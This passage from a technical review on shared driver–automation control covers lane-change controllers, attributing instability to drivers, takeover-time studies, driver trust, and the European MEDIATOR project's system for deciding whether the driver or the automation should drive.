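Another approach is to design the controller on the assumption that it will sometimes misjudge the driver. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (Wu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) simulates a car that has to adjust its speed to merge between two others. The driver switches at random between two hidden modes, one for when she finds the task easy and one for when she finds it hard. The controller has only an imperfect guess of the current mode. It adds its own acceleration to the driver's instead of averaging the two, so her command keeps its full weight.

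The measure of stability is the speed of the vehicle behind, which has to react if the merging car brakes or surges. The controller limits how far these disturbances spread, even when some of its estimates about the driver are wrong. In simulations based on recorded lane changes, it reduced speed fluctuations and shortened the manoeuvre. A version that intervened as little as possible was more comfortable, but somewhat less stable and efficient.

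This controller doesn't need to decide whether the driver is trustworthy, so it avoids many of the errors a trust score can introduce. But its guarantee depends on a model of how often drivers switch modes and how often the guess is wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) also aim to limit the effect of unpredictable drivers. In *Adaptive Authority Allocation Approach for Shared Steering Control System*, they use a reference model to calculate how much authority the driver and the automation should each have.

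### When the automation is failing

In *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation*, Huang, Lv and colleagues (2021) point out that work on shared control usually assumes the automation is more reliable than the driver. Their scheme gives the driver more authority as the automation gets worse.

The controller predicts where the car will be in half a second if it follows the automation's possibly faulty commands. It then scores the risk of leaving the safe part of the road or hitting another vehicle. As the risk rises, the controller lowers the limit on the automation's authority, and the driver has to supply the rest of the steering or acceleration.

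In one simulation, the car was travelling at 54 km/h when a fault threw the automation's steering angle off by about 17 degrees within a second. In another, a fault added 3 m/s² to the car's acceleration on a tight bend. The car stayed on course both times because the simulated driver compensated. This driver was a formula that always aimed for a safe path, with a delay of 0.2 seconds. Huang and colleagues based its settings on five people who each made 20 lane changes in a driving simulator. The formula doesn't account for panic or distraction, so the results apply only to a driver who is ready to act and responds correctly.

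The table compares this rule with one that, like the blowout controller, judges the driver.

| Situation | Rule that judges the driver | Rule that judges the automation |
|---|---|---|
| Automation works, driver steers badly | Less authority for the driver | Less authority for the driver |
| Automation fails, driver steers well | More | More |
| Automation works, driver steers well | More | Less |
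| Automation fails, driver steers badly | Less | More |

The last row describes a blowout with a panicking driver. A rule based only on the automation would give her more authority when she is most likely to misuse it, while a rule based only on her would give more authority to automation that can no longer steer properly. Huang and colleagues' risk score also doesn't identify who caused the danger, so if the driver steered towards the edge of the road, the risk would rise and she could receive even more authority.

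A sensible rule therefore needs both estimates. If both are low, stopping may be better than sharing the steering in any proportion, because the average of two commands can be worse than either. For example, if the driver steers 4 degrees left around an obstacle and the automation steers 4 degrees right, giving them equal authority sends the car straight into the obstacle.

*Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025) resolves such conflicts in the driver's favour. Its controller multiplies the driver's steering input by the automation's and sums the products over a short period. If both steer the same way, the sum is positive and the automation gets more authority. If they steer in opposite directions, the sum is negative and the driver dominates. This would work for the panicking driver who steers 8 degrees right when 2 would do, because the automation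 is also steering right. But if she steered 8 degrees left, in the direction of the pull, the rule would put her in charge.

Some evidence from real people suggests that sharing control helps when something fails. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of dividing control between the human and the automation with letting either one drive alone. People hit fewer obstacles under fault conditions when control was shared.

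### Who caused the swerve

A car that judges its driver by its own stability has to estimate how much of any instability the driver caused. Suppose a car is on a straight motorway at 90 km/h with its automation steering straight ahead. In the car's model of its own motion, each degree of steering at the front wheels produces a yaw rate of 6 degrees per second. The sensors record a yaw rate of 3 degrees per second to the left. Either a gust of wind or a steering error of half a degree could have caused it.

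The car can calculate how much the driver's steering contributes to the yaw rate and subtract that from the measured yaw rate. The remainder is the yaw rate the car would have had without her steering. In this invented example, positive numbers mean left.

| What happened | Driver's steering (degrees) | Measured yaw rate (degrees per second) | Yaw rate without her | Effect of her steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
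| Steering error, no wind | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0 | Worse by 3.0 |
| Gust, she holds the wheel still | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | None |
| Gust, she corrects it | −0.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 | Better by 1.8 |
| Gust, she steers the wrong way | 0.3 | 4.8 | 3.0 | Worse by 1.8 |

Scoring drivers only on the measured yaw rate would give the same poor score to the driver who made the error and the one who held the wheel still. It would also penalize the driver who corrected for the gust, because her car still swerved, even though she deserves credit for removing more than half of the disturbance.

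This calculation depends on the accuracy of the car's model of itself, which a blowout can invalidate in a tenth of a second. Earlier models predicted that a car always veers towards the burst tyre. Li, Chen and colleagues question this in *Should a Vehicle Always Deviate to the Tire Blowout Side?* and propose a model that includes the toe angle, the slight inward or outward angle of the wheels. If a car's software predicts a pull to the left and the car veers right, it may attribute the difference to the driver.

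Even the recorded steering may not come from the driver. *A Control Algorithm for Electric Power Steering of Tire Blowout Vehicle* (2013) describes how a blowout puts a sudden torque on the steering wheel and can frighten the driver into making mistakes. The burst is over before most people could respond. The five drivers in Huang and colleagues' sample had an average lag of 0.17 seconds even when making lane changes they had been told to make. A wheel movement in the first tenth of a second after a blowout is therefore unlikely to be the driver's response.

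### Judging the decision instead of the result

Knowing that the driver caused the instability isn't enough to judge them, because they may have had a good reason. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) partly solve this in *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control* by comparing the driver's action with the best one available.

The simulations use a danger scale on which lower numbers are safer and a negative number means the car can still avoid a collision. V is the danger value if the car takes the best actions from now on. Q is the danger value if the car first takes the driver's action and then acts as well as possible. The driver's score, called insight, is Q/V, limited to between 0 and 1.

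Suppose V is −10 as a car approaches a stationary lorry. A hard swerve might have a Q of −9 and score 0.9, despite its high lateral acceleration. Continuing smoothly towards the lorry might have a Q of −1 and score 0.1, even though every stability measure would be excellent until the crash.

Zhao and colleagues also score the driver's ability, but this score depends only on how dangerous the car's current position is. If a lorry sheds its load in front of an excellent driver, her ability score drops before she has done anything. The machine's share of the steering is

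machine's share = the larger of a set minimum and (1 − insight) × (1 − ability)

after a conversion that puts both scores on a scale from 0 to 1. If the converted ability is 0.2, a converted insight of 0.9 gives the machine a share of 0.08, and one of 0.1 gives it 0.72. The machine therefore intervenes strongly only when the situation is dangerous and the driver is responding badly.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the danger values from more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres by four drivers, then trained the controller with simulated manoeuvres. With an insight score of 0.3, the car avoided a collision in 93.4% of cases, compared with 83.7% and 89.2% for two other methods. With a score of 0.7, all three methods avoided a collision every time, so the choice of controller affected safety only when the driver responded poorly. They also tested their controller in a real car.

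The insight score depends on the car detecting the obstacle. It hardly changes with the driver's actions when no known obstacle is near. If a driver swerved around something the sensors had missed, her score would probably not fall, but it would not rise either.

### How shared control hides the evidence

A controller that corrects a driver's mistakes also makes those mistakes harder to observe. Li, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Human Adaptation and Trust on Shared Control*, simulated a double lane change in which the car followed a weighted average of the driver's steering and the controller's. They varied how well the driver had adapted to the controller and the driver's trust in it. Neither had a significant effect on the car's stability, because the controller filtered the driver's steering. But distrust greatly increased the driver's steering effort, even when the driver had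 adapted well.

This is good for safety but makes trust harder to estimate, because a car that takes authority away from a driver also loses much of its evidence about her. In the motorway example, two drivers who made steering errors of 0.5 and 2 degrees would produce yaw rates of 3 and 12 degrees per second if they steered alone, which are easy to tell apart. If the automation had 90% of the authority, the yaw rates would be only 0.3 and 1.2 degrees per second, and wind and sensor noise could easily hide the difference. With the same amount of noise, the car would need about 100 times as many observations to distinguish the drivers equally well.

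The car could instead judge the driver's command before blending it with its own, but drivers adapt to the blending. If the automation has 80% of the authority and steers straight ahead, a driver who wants the wheels to turn 1 degree has to command 5 degrees. The car might judge this excessive, lower her trust score, and raise the automation's share to 90%, so that she would have to command 10 degrees. Her steering would look worse and worse even though she still wanted the same 1-degree turn.

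*Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) found part of this effect in simulation. When the driver tried to avoid an obstacle and the automation didn't, the driver had to put more effort into steering the more authority the automation had. The paper's remedy was to monitor the driver's intention over a short period and switch the weights automatically. But after a switch, the driver's input dropped suddenly, which a car might misclassify as a lapse of attention.

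Adaptation also matters in a handover. Li, Li and colleagues found that suddenly giving the driver full control without notification endangered the car, because the driver could not readjust immediately. A driver used to asking for 5 degrees of steering to get 1 would now get all 5. At 90 km/h, that would require a lateral acceleration of about 13 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. The resulting skid would look like poor takeover quality, even though the driver had learned the habit from the automation.

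### What simulated drivers cannot show

A simulated driver makes only the mistakes a programmer has included. According to Grantome, the US grant behind the blowout research proposed representing the driver with an equation that converts the car's departure from its lane into a delayed steering response. The project aimed to cover a wide range of skills and emotional states. Such an equation can represent a driver who steers too late or too far, but not one who lets go of the wheel or argues with a passenger.

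A simulation can also be circular. If the programmer represents panic as large, fast steering, and the trust score falls after such steering, the score will detect the simulated panic very well. That would confirm that the software works as designed, but not that real drivers panic this way.

A simulation also can't establish how common panic is. Suppose that after a blowout, 90% of panicking drivers and 30% of calm ones make a large, fast steering movement. If half of all drivers panic, someone who steers this way has a 75% chance of being in a panic, but if only a tenth panic, the chance is 25%. The movement should therefore lower the car's trust in the driver much more in the first case, and only data from real people can show which case applies.

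Recorded traffic is more realistic, but the people in the recordings cannot react to a new controller. Testing with people has been uneven. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020) compared the model-based steering controllers that at least one real driver had tried. Passing a test with as few as one driver shows little about how a controller would judge the range of people who might be driving when a tyre bursts.

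## Experiments on what drivers' handover responses reveal

Evidence about real handovers has to come from experiments with people. To learn from its user's responses, a vehicle needs a baseline for ordinary responses and a way to estimate how much of a response is due to the driver and how much to the road, the alert or the vehicle's own past behaviour.

### The standard experiment

In the usual experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and works on a side task, such as reading or a quiz, while the simulated car drives itself. The car then approaches something it can't handle, such as roadworks or a stationary vehicle, and issues a takeover request. The time budget is the time from this request until the car would hit the obstacle or reach the limit of its automation.

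*Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control* describes a typical experiment of this kind, which Schwarz, Brown and colleagues ran at the University of Iowa. Twenty people sat in a full car cab inside a dome that moves to reproduce acceleration and braking. After a seven-minute practice, each made two half-hour motorway drives while answering trivia questions on a tablet. In one drive the car requested a takeover at all five events: roadworks, missing lane lines, a sharp curve, a slow vehicle ahead and the motorway exit. In the other it handled the first three by itself. The time budgets ranged from 5 to 30 seconds.

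Researchers can record several responses to each request.

| Response | Definition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No response | The person does not take over within the time budget | Whether they missed the request or refused it |
| First glance | Time until the person looks up at the road | Whether they understood what they saw |
| Takeover time | Time until they brake, steer or press a button to take control | Whether they were ready to drive |
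| First action | Braking, steering or both | Whether it was the right choice |
| Takeover quality | How well they drive in the following seconds, judged by steering, speed, lane position and near misses | Whether the person or the situation caused any instability |

Takeover time is the most common measure, partly because a simulator can record it automatically. But pressing a button counts as a takeover, just as steering around an obstacle does, and a driver can press a button before she has understood anything about the road.

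### How long drivers take

At the first four events in the Iowa experiment, drivers took control an average of 4.13 seconds after the request (standard deviation 1.04 seconds). The exit was different because the car announced it in three ten-second stages of increasing urgency. One group responded after about 8 seconds, a larger group after about 22, and one person after nearly 32.

In *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015) found a similar pattern with prototype cars on test tracks. According to Schwarz and colleagues' summary, drivers responded to an urgent alert in 2.3 seconds on average when there was no threat on the road, and in 2.1 seconds when there was one. They took 17 seconds to respond to a staged alert that began with a message to prepare for manual control. The countdown with that message may explain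 part of the delay. A car that scored its user on speed alone would rate her far lower after the staged alert, even though she had only used the time the alert gave her.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides the largest set of figures, combining 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The experiments reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Some experiments compared two conditions directly, which gives a better idea of what causes the differences.

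| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a device in the hand | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed before the request (few experiments) | 1.19 seconds longer |
| A visual side task with the hands free | 0.29 seconds longer |
| A second takeover instead of a first | 1.00 second shorter |
| A sound instead of a purely visual request (few experiments) | 1.41 seconds shorter |

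Most of these effects have little to do with how good the driver is. The woman at the roadworks would probably respond sooner if she put her book down, if the car used a chime, or if she had taken over once before. A car that judged her by her first takeover would tend to underestimate her. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, and they call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

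A car therefore has to compare each takeover time with the usual time for that request. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which the meta-analysis summarises, found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds with a time budget of 3 seconds and 2.69 seconds with a budget of 6 seconds. A response after 2.7 seconds is about average with the 6-second budget, but with the 3-second budget it is more than twice the average and leaves only 0.3 seconds to avoid the obstacle.

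Such corrections are uncertain when studies conflict. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found, from only a few experiments, that traffic lengthened takeover times by about half a second. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, instead links heavier traffic to shorter times. Both effects are plausible, because other vehicles make the decision harder but also more urgent.

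Averages also don't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and those drivers matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individuals may take much longer than the averages in the meta-analysis, and that collisions are outliers among takeover times. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long upper tail typical of human reaction times. Even if a car allowed every driver 6 seconds, twice the average, about 4% of takeovers would take longer.

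### Fast takeovers that go badly

The Iowa experiment shows that drivers can respond quickly to a handover without taking over well. Drivers had their hands or feet on the controls within about four seconds, but many took more than 20 seconds to return to a normal pattern of looking at the road. Their steering also varied more during the first 30 seconds than during the next 30. Schwarz and colleagues conclude that a driver may be vulnerable to missing a hazard for 15 to 25 seconds after taking over.

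The gaze figure probably overstates the delay. Schwarz and colleagues measured the share of time that drivers looked at the road ahead over a running window of 17 seconds, and estimated when it would reach 70%. If the window covers the preceding 17 seconds, a driver who looked up at the moment of takeover and kept watching the road would still need about 12 seconds to reach 70%. The steering result doesn't depend on this window, but it comes from only 20 people, and the experiment didn't test whether they would miss a sudden hazard after the takeover.

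Some of the clearest evidence that faster takeovers can be worse comes from an experiment by Gold and colleagues, which Schwarz and colleagues describe. Drivers received a takeover request either five or seven seconds before an obstacle. They could take over within a couple of seconds in both cases, but with five seconds they braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots. With seven, they used some of the extra time to decide what to do, and so avoided braking suddenly. A review of eleven studies by Radlmayr and Bengler, which the meta-analysis also summarises, likewise found that drivers given more time took over more slowly but better.

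A score based on response speed alone would rank a driver who brakes hard within a second, without noticing the van behind, above one who takes three seconds to check her mirror and then slows gently.

As with help requests, the car can avoid this by keeping two counts. Suppose it has made 40 takeover requests to a user in similar conditions. She responded in time to 38 of them, but drove well after only 30. Her reliability would be 0.95 if the car counted prompt responses and 0.75 if it counted good outcomes. Only the first figure is above the 0.83 needed for a handover in the four-option example.

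Recent research also distinguishes between these quantities. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews takeover time, time budget and takeover performance, and *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) treats performance as having several dimensions.

The car also has to choose how long to measure the driver's steering after a handover. If steering takes up to 30 seconds to settle, a score based on the first five seconds can miss most of the driver's recovery. A longer measurement covers more of the recovery, but it also includes more of the effects of bends, gusts and other vehicles, which are unrelated to the driver's readiness.

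### Predicting a takeover before requesting it

Scoring a takeover afterward is too late to prevent a bad one, so researchers have also tried to predict performance. *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018) presents regression models based on 753 takeovers in driving simulators. The researchers checked these models against another 729 takeovers from five experiments, most of them run by unrelated teams. The models predicted takeover time, the time left before a collision and the probability of a crash accurately, and braking moderately well.

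The strongest influences were the time budget, traffic density and whether the driver had taken over before. The side task, the lane and the driver's age explained little. A car that ignored the conditions would therefore attribute to its user many differences caused by the road and the request. But the finding may not apply to every hazard. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues note that in all the experiments behind the models, the hazard was two crashed vehicles blocking the car's lane.

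*DeepTake* (2020) describes an early system that used more information about the individual driver. It combined physiological measurements, a pre-drive survey, the type of side task and vehicle data. Neural networks separately predicted whether the driver would take over, how quickly, and how well, with three classes each for speed and quality. A car could use such predictions to issue its request earlier to a driver who was likely to be slow.

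Researchers are still studying that use. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) is about adapting the time budget, and *When Context Dominates* looks for signs of readiness in several kinds of data while varying the hazard and the driver's mental load.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of how well a system predicts takeovers, because bad takeovers are usually rare. Suppose 50 takeovers in 1,000 go badly. A system that always predicts success is right 95% of the time but is useless because it never detects a bad takeover. Another system detects 40 of the 50 bad takeovers but also raises a false alarm for 95 of the 950 good ones. It is far more useful, although its accuracy is only 89.5%. Even so, only about 30% of the takeovers it flags would have gone badly, so if the car stopped at every flag, most of its stops would be unnecessary. False alarms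 would do much less harm if the car responded to flags by requesting the takeover earlier.

### How the driver's trust distorts the response

Drivers' takeover time and quality depend partly on what they think of the car, so even a perfect record of both would not measure the driver alone. A 2023 simulator experiment shows how large this effect can be. Thirty people rode with small talking robots that described events on the road and asked them to take over. The robots gave half of the participants only accurate information, while a third of what they told the other half was wrong.

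People with the accurate robots took control an average of 1.54 seconds after the request, compared with 2.45 seconds for those with the inaccurate ones. The researchers suggest that the second group took longer because they checked the road for confirmation before acting. Checking an unreliable source is sensible, but a car would record the delay as slowness.

Some of the robots gave the reason for a request immediately, and with these, accuracy made no significant difference to how often people complied. Others gave a reason only if the driver asked, and with these, people complied less often when the information was unreliable. This second result depends on very few refusals, since participants refused only nine of about 240 requests. The two groups did not report significantly different levels of trust in a questionnaire, so their behaviour may reflect specific doubts about the information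 more than a general attitude to the car.

The effect on takeover time is also hard to correct for in an individual driver, because the two groups' times overlap. Both groups had a standard deviation of 1.10 seconds. If the times were normally distributed, someone who knew only a driver's takeover time could guess her group correctly about two times in three.

Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, studied whether people take over from an automated car without being asked. They showed 100 online participants nine videos each, in which an automated car approached a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. Participants imagined themselves in the driver's seat and chose whether to take over. They then saw the outcome and rated their trust in the car.

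People with less trust took over more often. Takeovers were most common for pedestrians and least common for the truck. A model that included trust fitted people's choices better than one that included only the type of incident, with log-likelihoods of −359 and −447 respectively (values closer to zero are better). If these totals cover all 900 choices, the model with trust assigned a typical probability of 67% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 61% for the model without it. Trust clearly mattered, but much of the behaviour remained unexplained.

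The car in these videos would have handled every incident safely, so every takeover was unnecessary, but participants did not know this. A car that lowered its trust in people for unnecessary takeovers would penalise those who were most careful around pedestrians. Participants' trust in the car was also more likely to rise when they left it in control. Someone who always takes over never finds out that the car would have coped. Similarly, a car that never relies on its user cannot find out how reliable she is.

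People who trusted the car took over less in the videos, whereas people with a reliable source took over sooner in the simulator. These results are consistent if a driver can trust the car's driving and its warnings separately.

| | Trusts the warnings | Doubts the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the car's driving | Looks away, but responds to a request | Looks away and may ignore a request |
| Doubts the car's driving | Watches the road and responds to a request | Watches the road and decides for herself when to take over |

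These four types are an interpretation of the results, and neither experiment tested them. But they suggest that a single score for the driver's natural trust would not be enough to correct the car's estimate of her.

Asking drivers how much they trust the car would not solve the problem either. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) had 42 students watch videos of an automated car in three sessions. In each session, one group first watched ten videos in which the car always succeeded, while the other watched ten in which it always failed. Both groups then watched 20 more, in which the car failed once, four times or six times. Their stated trust soon matched the car's actual performance, but their choices about taking over still depended on whether they had first seen it succeed or fail. A record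 of which of the car's failures the user has witnessed would be more informative.

That record can change quickly. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, analysed data from 50 people who each made four simulated drives of about five minutes. During each drive the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely, and in half of the drives it gave no warning. Before the experiment, 74% agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle, and afterwards 28% did. Their trust during the drives was also lower when the car failed without a warning. A driver therefore responds to the fourth failure with a different attitude than to the first, and a car that combined all four responses into one estimate would miss the change it had caused.

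People don't all react to the car's mistakes in the same way. For an earlier paper, *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2019) had 19 students adjust a trust rating during 16 short simulated drives. Some drives included a false alarm. When the false alarm came late, trust fell within ten seconds in 21 of 75 drives and rose in 17. At least three students had both reactions, so a car could not assume that each false alarm had made its user less trusting.

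### When refusing is the right decision

A driver who doesn't do what the car asks may have been asleep, or may have understood the situation better than the car did. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied how people weigh a car's suggestions. They first asked 315 people to rate how much they would gain or lose from different decisions about choosing a route, overtaking and avoiding a collision. The value of a decision is then

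value = p × (gain or loss if the car is right) + (1 − p) × (gain or loss if the car is wrong)

where p is the car's accuracy. The researchers compared the value of the decisions people actually made with the highest value they could have achieved.

As an invented example of the same rule, suppose a driver gains 6 points for following a correct suggestion and loses 8 for following a wrong one. She gains 4 for rejecting a wrong suggestion and loses 5 for rejecting a correct one. If the car is right 80% of the time, following its suggestion is worth 3.2 points on average and rejecting it −3.2. If the car is right only half the time, following is worth −1 and rejecting −0.5, so she should reject the suggestion. She should follow the car only if it is right more than about 52% of the time.

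Two simulator experiments, each with 54 people, tested how close drivers come to this standard. When they had more than 3.5 seconds, their decisions were close to the best available. With less time, they tended to make the cautious choice whatever the car suggested, for example by always avoiding a possible collision. The standard is based on drivers' own ratings of gains and losses, so a decision can meet it and still be unsafe.

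A driver who always makes the cautious choice under pressure gives the same response whether the car is right or wrong. Her quick answers therefore contain little information about the situation, like those of the user who taps "yes" without looking, and they are poor evidence of how well she would decide with more time. At the roadworks, the car could test her judgement by asking eight seconds before the gap, since a question two seconds before it would mostly test her reflexes.

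A driver who resists the car's steering can also be right. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people supervise a simulated car as it overtook slower traffic on a country road. In every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist it had failed to detect, and the driver had to prevent the crash. A controller that took authority away from drivers who opposed it would have made these crashes more likely.

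Drivers who struggled more against the automation's steering also felt less understood by the car. The researchers consider this finding preliminary because their participants had similar backgrounds. If the link is real, a car could treat a struggle over the steering as a sign of disagreement and check its plan before lowering its trust in the driver.

How a car should interpret an ignored takeover request depends on how often its past requests were necessary. Suppose its user is inattentive 20% of the time and ignores 60% of requests when inattentive. If the car's requests are nearly always necessary, she may ignore only 5% of them when attentive, so an ignored request means a 75% chance that she was inattentive. If the car often issues needless requests, she may ignore 25% of them when attentive, and the chance that she was inattentive falls to 38%. An ignored request should therefore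 lower the car's trust in her much less in the second case.

Where she looked can help distinguish the two explanations. If she never looked up, she probably missed the request. If she looked at the road for three seconds and then kept her hands in her lap, she more likely decided not to take over, although she may not have understood what the car wanted. The car can then check what happened next. A clear lane supports her decision, while an emergency stop to avoid a lorry counts against it.

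The car should keep refusals in its records, whatever the reason for them. An average takeover time has to exclude people who never took over, such as the nine who refused in the 2023 experiment. If a user responds in three seconds to each of 19 requests and ignores the twentieth, her average is three seconds, which leaves out the one event that might have ended in a crash.

### One driver and a few takeovers

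Most of these findings are averages over groups, but a car has to judge one person. Each driver in the Iowa experiment received seven takeover requests. Suppose a car started with a uniform prior and observed a user handle seven takeovers well. It would estimate her reliability at 0.89, with a 95% credible interval from 0.63 to nearly 1. The probability that she was reliable enough for a handover in the four-option example would be about 77%. To raise that to 95%, the car would need to see a total of 16 good takeovers in a row, all in comparable conditions.

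The experiments also differ from ordinary driving in ways that probably make people look more reliable. Participants have just practised, and they know that something will happen soon. In Iowa, they received about seven requests in an hour, while a driver on a familiar motorway might go for weeks without one. An experiment of an hour or two can measure how much faster people respond the second time, but not whether they still respond quickly after six months with hardly any requests.

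Real emergencies are even harder to study. Only five of the 129 experiments in the meta-analysis used a real car. Researchers cannot put volunteers in serious danger, and ethical rules kept Sheng and colleagues from showing even videos of crashes in their online experiment. A participant who knows nobody can get hurt may stay calmer than a driver would on the road, or take the situation less seriously.

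A car could still use such experiments to set its starting estimate for a new user, before it has recorded any of her takeovers. But the participants' average age was below 30 in several of them, including those by Ayoub and colleagues, George and colleagues, and Correa-Jullian and colleagues. An estimate based on these groups would describe alert young adults who had just learned how the system worked, so a manufacturer would have no good reason to apply it unchanged to a 70-year-old at the end of a long drive.

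## Prototype systems that decide who is fitter to drive

Between 2019 and 2023, the European MEDIATOR project built prototypes that compare the driver's fitness to drive with the automation's and recommend which should be in control. SWOV, a Dutch road safety institute, coordinated the project with universities, carmakers and suppliers. The project's term "fitness", when applied to a person, means roughly what this report calls driver readiness.

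The project defined three modes of automated driving by how long the person can stop attending to the road. In Continuous Mediation, she has to keep watching the road. In Driver Standby, she may read but must be able to drive within seconds. In Time to Sleep, she may sleep, because the car will give her minutes to get ready to drive.

### Four modules and four times

MEDIATOR's functional requirements divide the system into four modules. The driver module estimates how fit the driver is, why her fitness has dropped and what might restore it. The automation module reports the state of the automation and supplies data on weather and traffic. The interface module communicates with the driver, and a central module uses all this information to choose an action.

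The comparison uses four forecasts, two for the driver and a matching two for the automation. Connected Automated Driving's *MEDIATOR behind the scenes* defines the driver's pair, and Connected Automated Driving also describes the automation's. The values in the table are invented for a car travelling at 90 km/h that learns of unmapped roadworks one kilometre ahead while its user is watching a film with her seat reclined.

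| Forecast | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to driver fitness | How long until she can drive safely | 60 seconds |
| Time to driver unfitness | How long until she can no longer do so | 20 minutes |
| Time to automation unfitness | How long until the automation can no longer drive safely | 40 seconds |
| Time to automation fitness | How long until the automation can drive again | 5 minutes |

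MEDIATOR's *Behavioural markers for degraded human performance* bases the driver's times on measured relationships between a driver's state and how well she drives. MEDIATOR calculates a fitness score for the automation from its own indicators and the conditions ahead. The time to automation unfitness is the time until the predicted score first falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, and the score is 0.9 on the open motorway and 0.3 at the roadworks 40 seconds ahead, the time to automation unfitness is 40 seconds.

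### When the automation's time runs out first

According to *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the project's final summary on CORDIS, the EU's research portal, the decision logic recommends switches between driver and automation, triggers corrective actions and enforces emergency actions. It also supplies the interface with information, such as how long the current mode will last. After choosing an action, the system monitors its progress and can make it more urgent.

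A handover is feasible only if the driver becomes fit before the automation becomes unfit, and then stays fit until the automation can drive again. In the example, the driver would stay fit through the five minutes of roadworks, but the handover isn't feasible because she needs 60 seconds to get ready and the automation becomes unfit in 40.

A corrective action might shorten the time she needs to get ready. Suppose a loud alert and an upright seat reduce it to 50 seconds, which is still too long. The car could also slow down. If it brakes gently to 60 km/h, it will reach the roadworks after about 58 seconds, so she should be ready with 8 seconds to spare.

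Otherwise the car has to stop. Braking from 90 km/h at 2.5 m/s² takes 125 metres, so a car that doesn't slow down early can drive the first 875 metres at full speed but must begin its minimal-risk manoeuvre within 35 seconds of learning about the roadworks. If it waited the full 40 seconds to find out whether she is ready, it would have no room to stop.

Why the driver is unfit also matters. *Guidelines for monitoring degraded driver performance* (Ahlström, De Winkel and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes fatigue caused by the task, such as long monotonous driving, from fatigue caused by lack of sleep. More stimulation can help a bored driver. If the woman had come from a night shift, however, the alert might wake her without making her fit to drive, because only sleep restores a sleepy driver.

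All four times are forecasts, and simply comparing them doesn't account for their uncertainty. Suppose the forecast 8-second margin has a standard error of 8 seconds. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability that she will be ready in time is 0.84, barely above the 0.83 needed for a handover in the four-option example.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology explored ways to automate the choice of who drives. Vermunt (2020), in *A Markov Decision Process approach to human-autonomous driving control logic*, treated it as a Markov decision process. Bakos (2021) simulated a car whose automation failed or left its operational design domain, and compared a hand-written decision tree with a neural network that learned by trial and error. The decision tree performed better and was easy to explain. A learned policy is therefore not automatically better, even when it can crash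 safely in simulation during training.

### Simulators and a car with two steering wheels

The project integrated its system into six prototypes: two driving simulators, a virtual-reality set-up, a computer simulation and two cars. More than 200 people took part in the evaluation, which produced 360 datasets. CORDIS's *MEdiating between Driver and Intelligent Automated Transport systems on Our Roads* describes the computer simulation as a study of how accurate the system's decisions were.

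*Results of the MEDIATOR driving simulator evaluation studies*, by Borowsky, Schwarz-Chassidim and colleagues, reports three studies. In one on fatigue at Ben-Gurion University, some drivers played a trivia game while supervising the automation. They stayed more aware of the traffic than drivers without the game, although physiological data and questionnaires showed no difference in fatigue. A car that judged fitness from those fatigue measures alone would have missed the difference in awareness.

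Drivers also received alerts about road hazards. The alerts drew their attention to the hazards whether or not they played trivia, and the interface was still effective when the drivers returned a week later.

The third study, at Chemnitz University of Technology, focused on the opinions of participants aged 19 to 75. Of these, 88% intended to use the system in future cars and 86% expected it to make roads safer. Their average trust score was 5.5 out of 7. These results measure natural trust, so they don't show whether the system judged its drivers correctly.

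Fiorentino, Ahlström and colleagues (2023), in *Results of the on-road studies*, describe the trials on public roads.

| Study | Participants | Who drove | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 16 | A professional driver, posing as the automation | Try out the interface |
| Sweden, interface comparison | 50, including 13 straight from a night shift | A project driver, posing as the automation | Compare the full interface with a simpler one |
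| Sweden, technical test | 7 professional drivers, each making ten drives | The participant, with real Level 2 automation | Test the complete system |

The first two studies used a right-hand-drive Jeep. The driver on the right used the real controls, while the participant sat on the left behind a dummy wheel and pedals. This let the researchers study modes that no available car offered, including one in which people could sleep. But the participants never controlled the car, so the researchers could not measure takeover quality in the largest on-road study.

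In the interface comparison, each participant rode about 82 kilometres on two different days, once with each interface. The full interface showed how long the current mode would last, explained why a handover was coming and warned distracted drivers. The simpler interface used basic icons and sounds and gave no distraction warnings.

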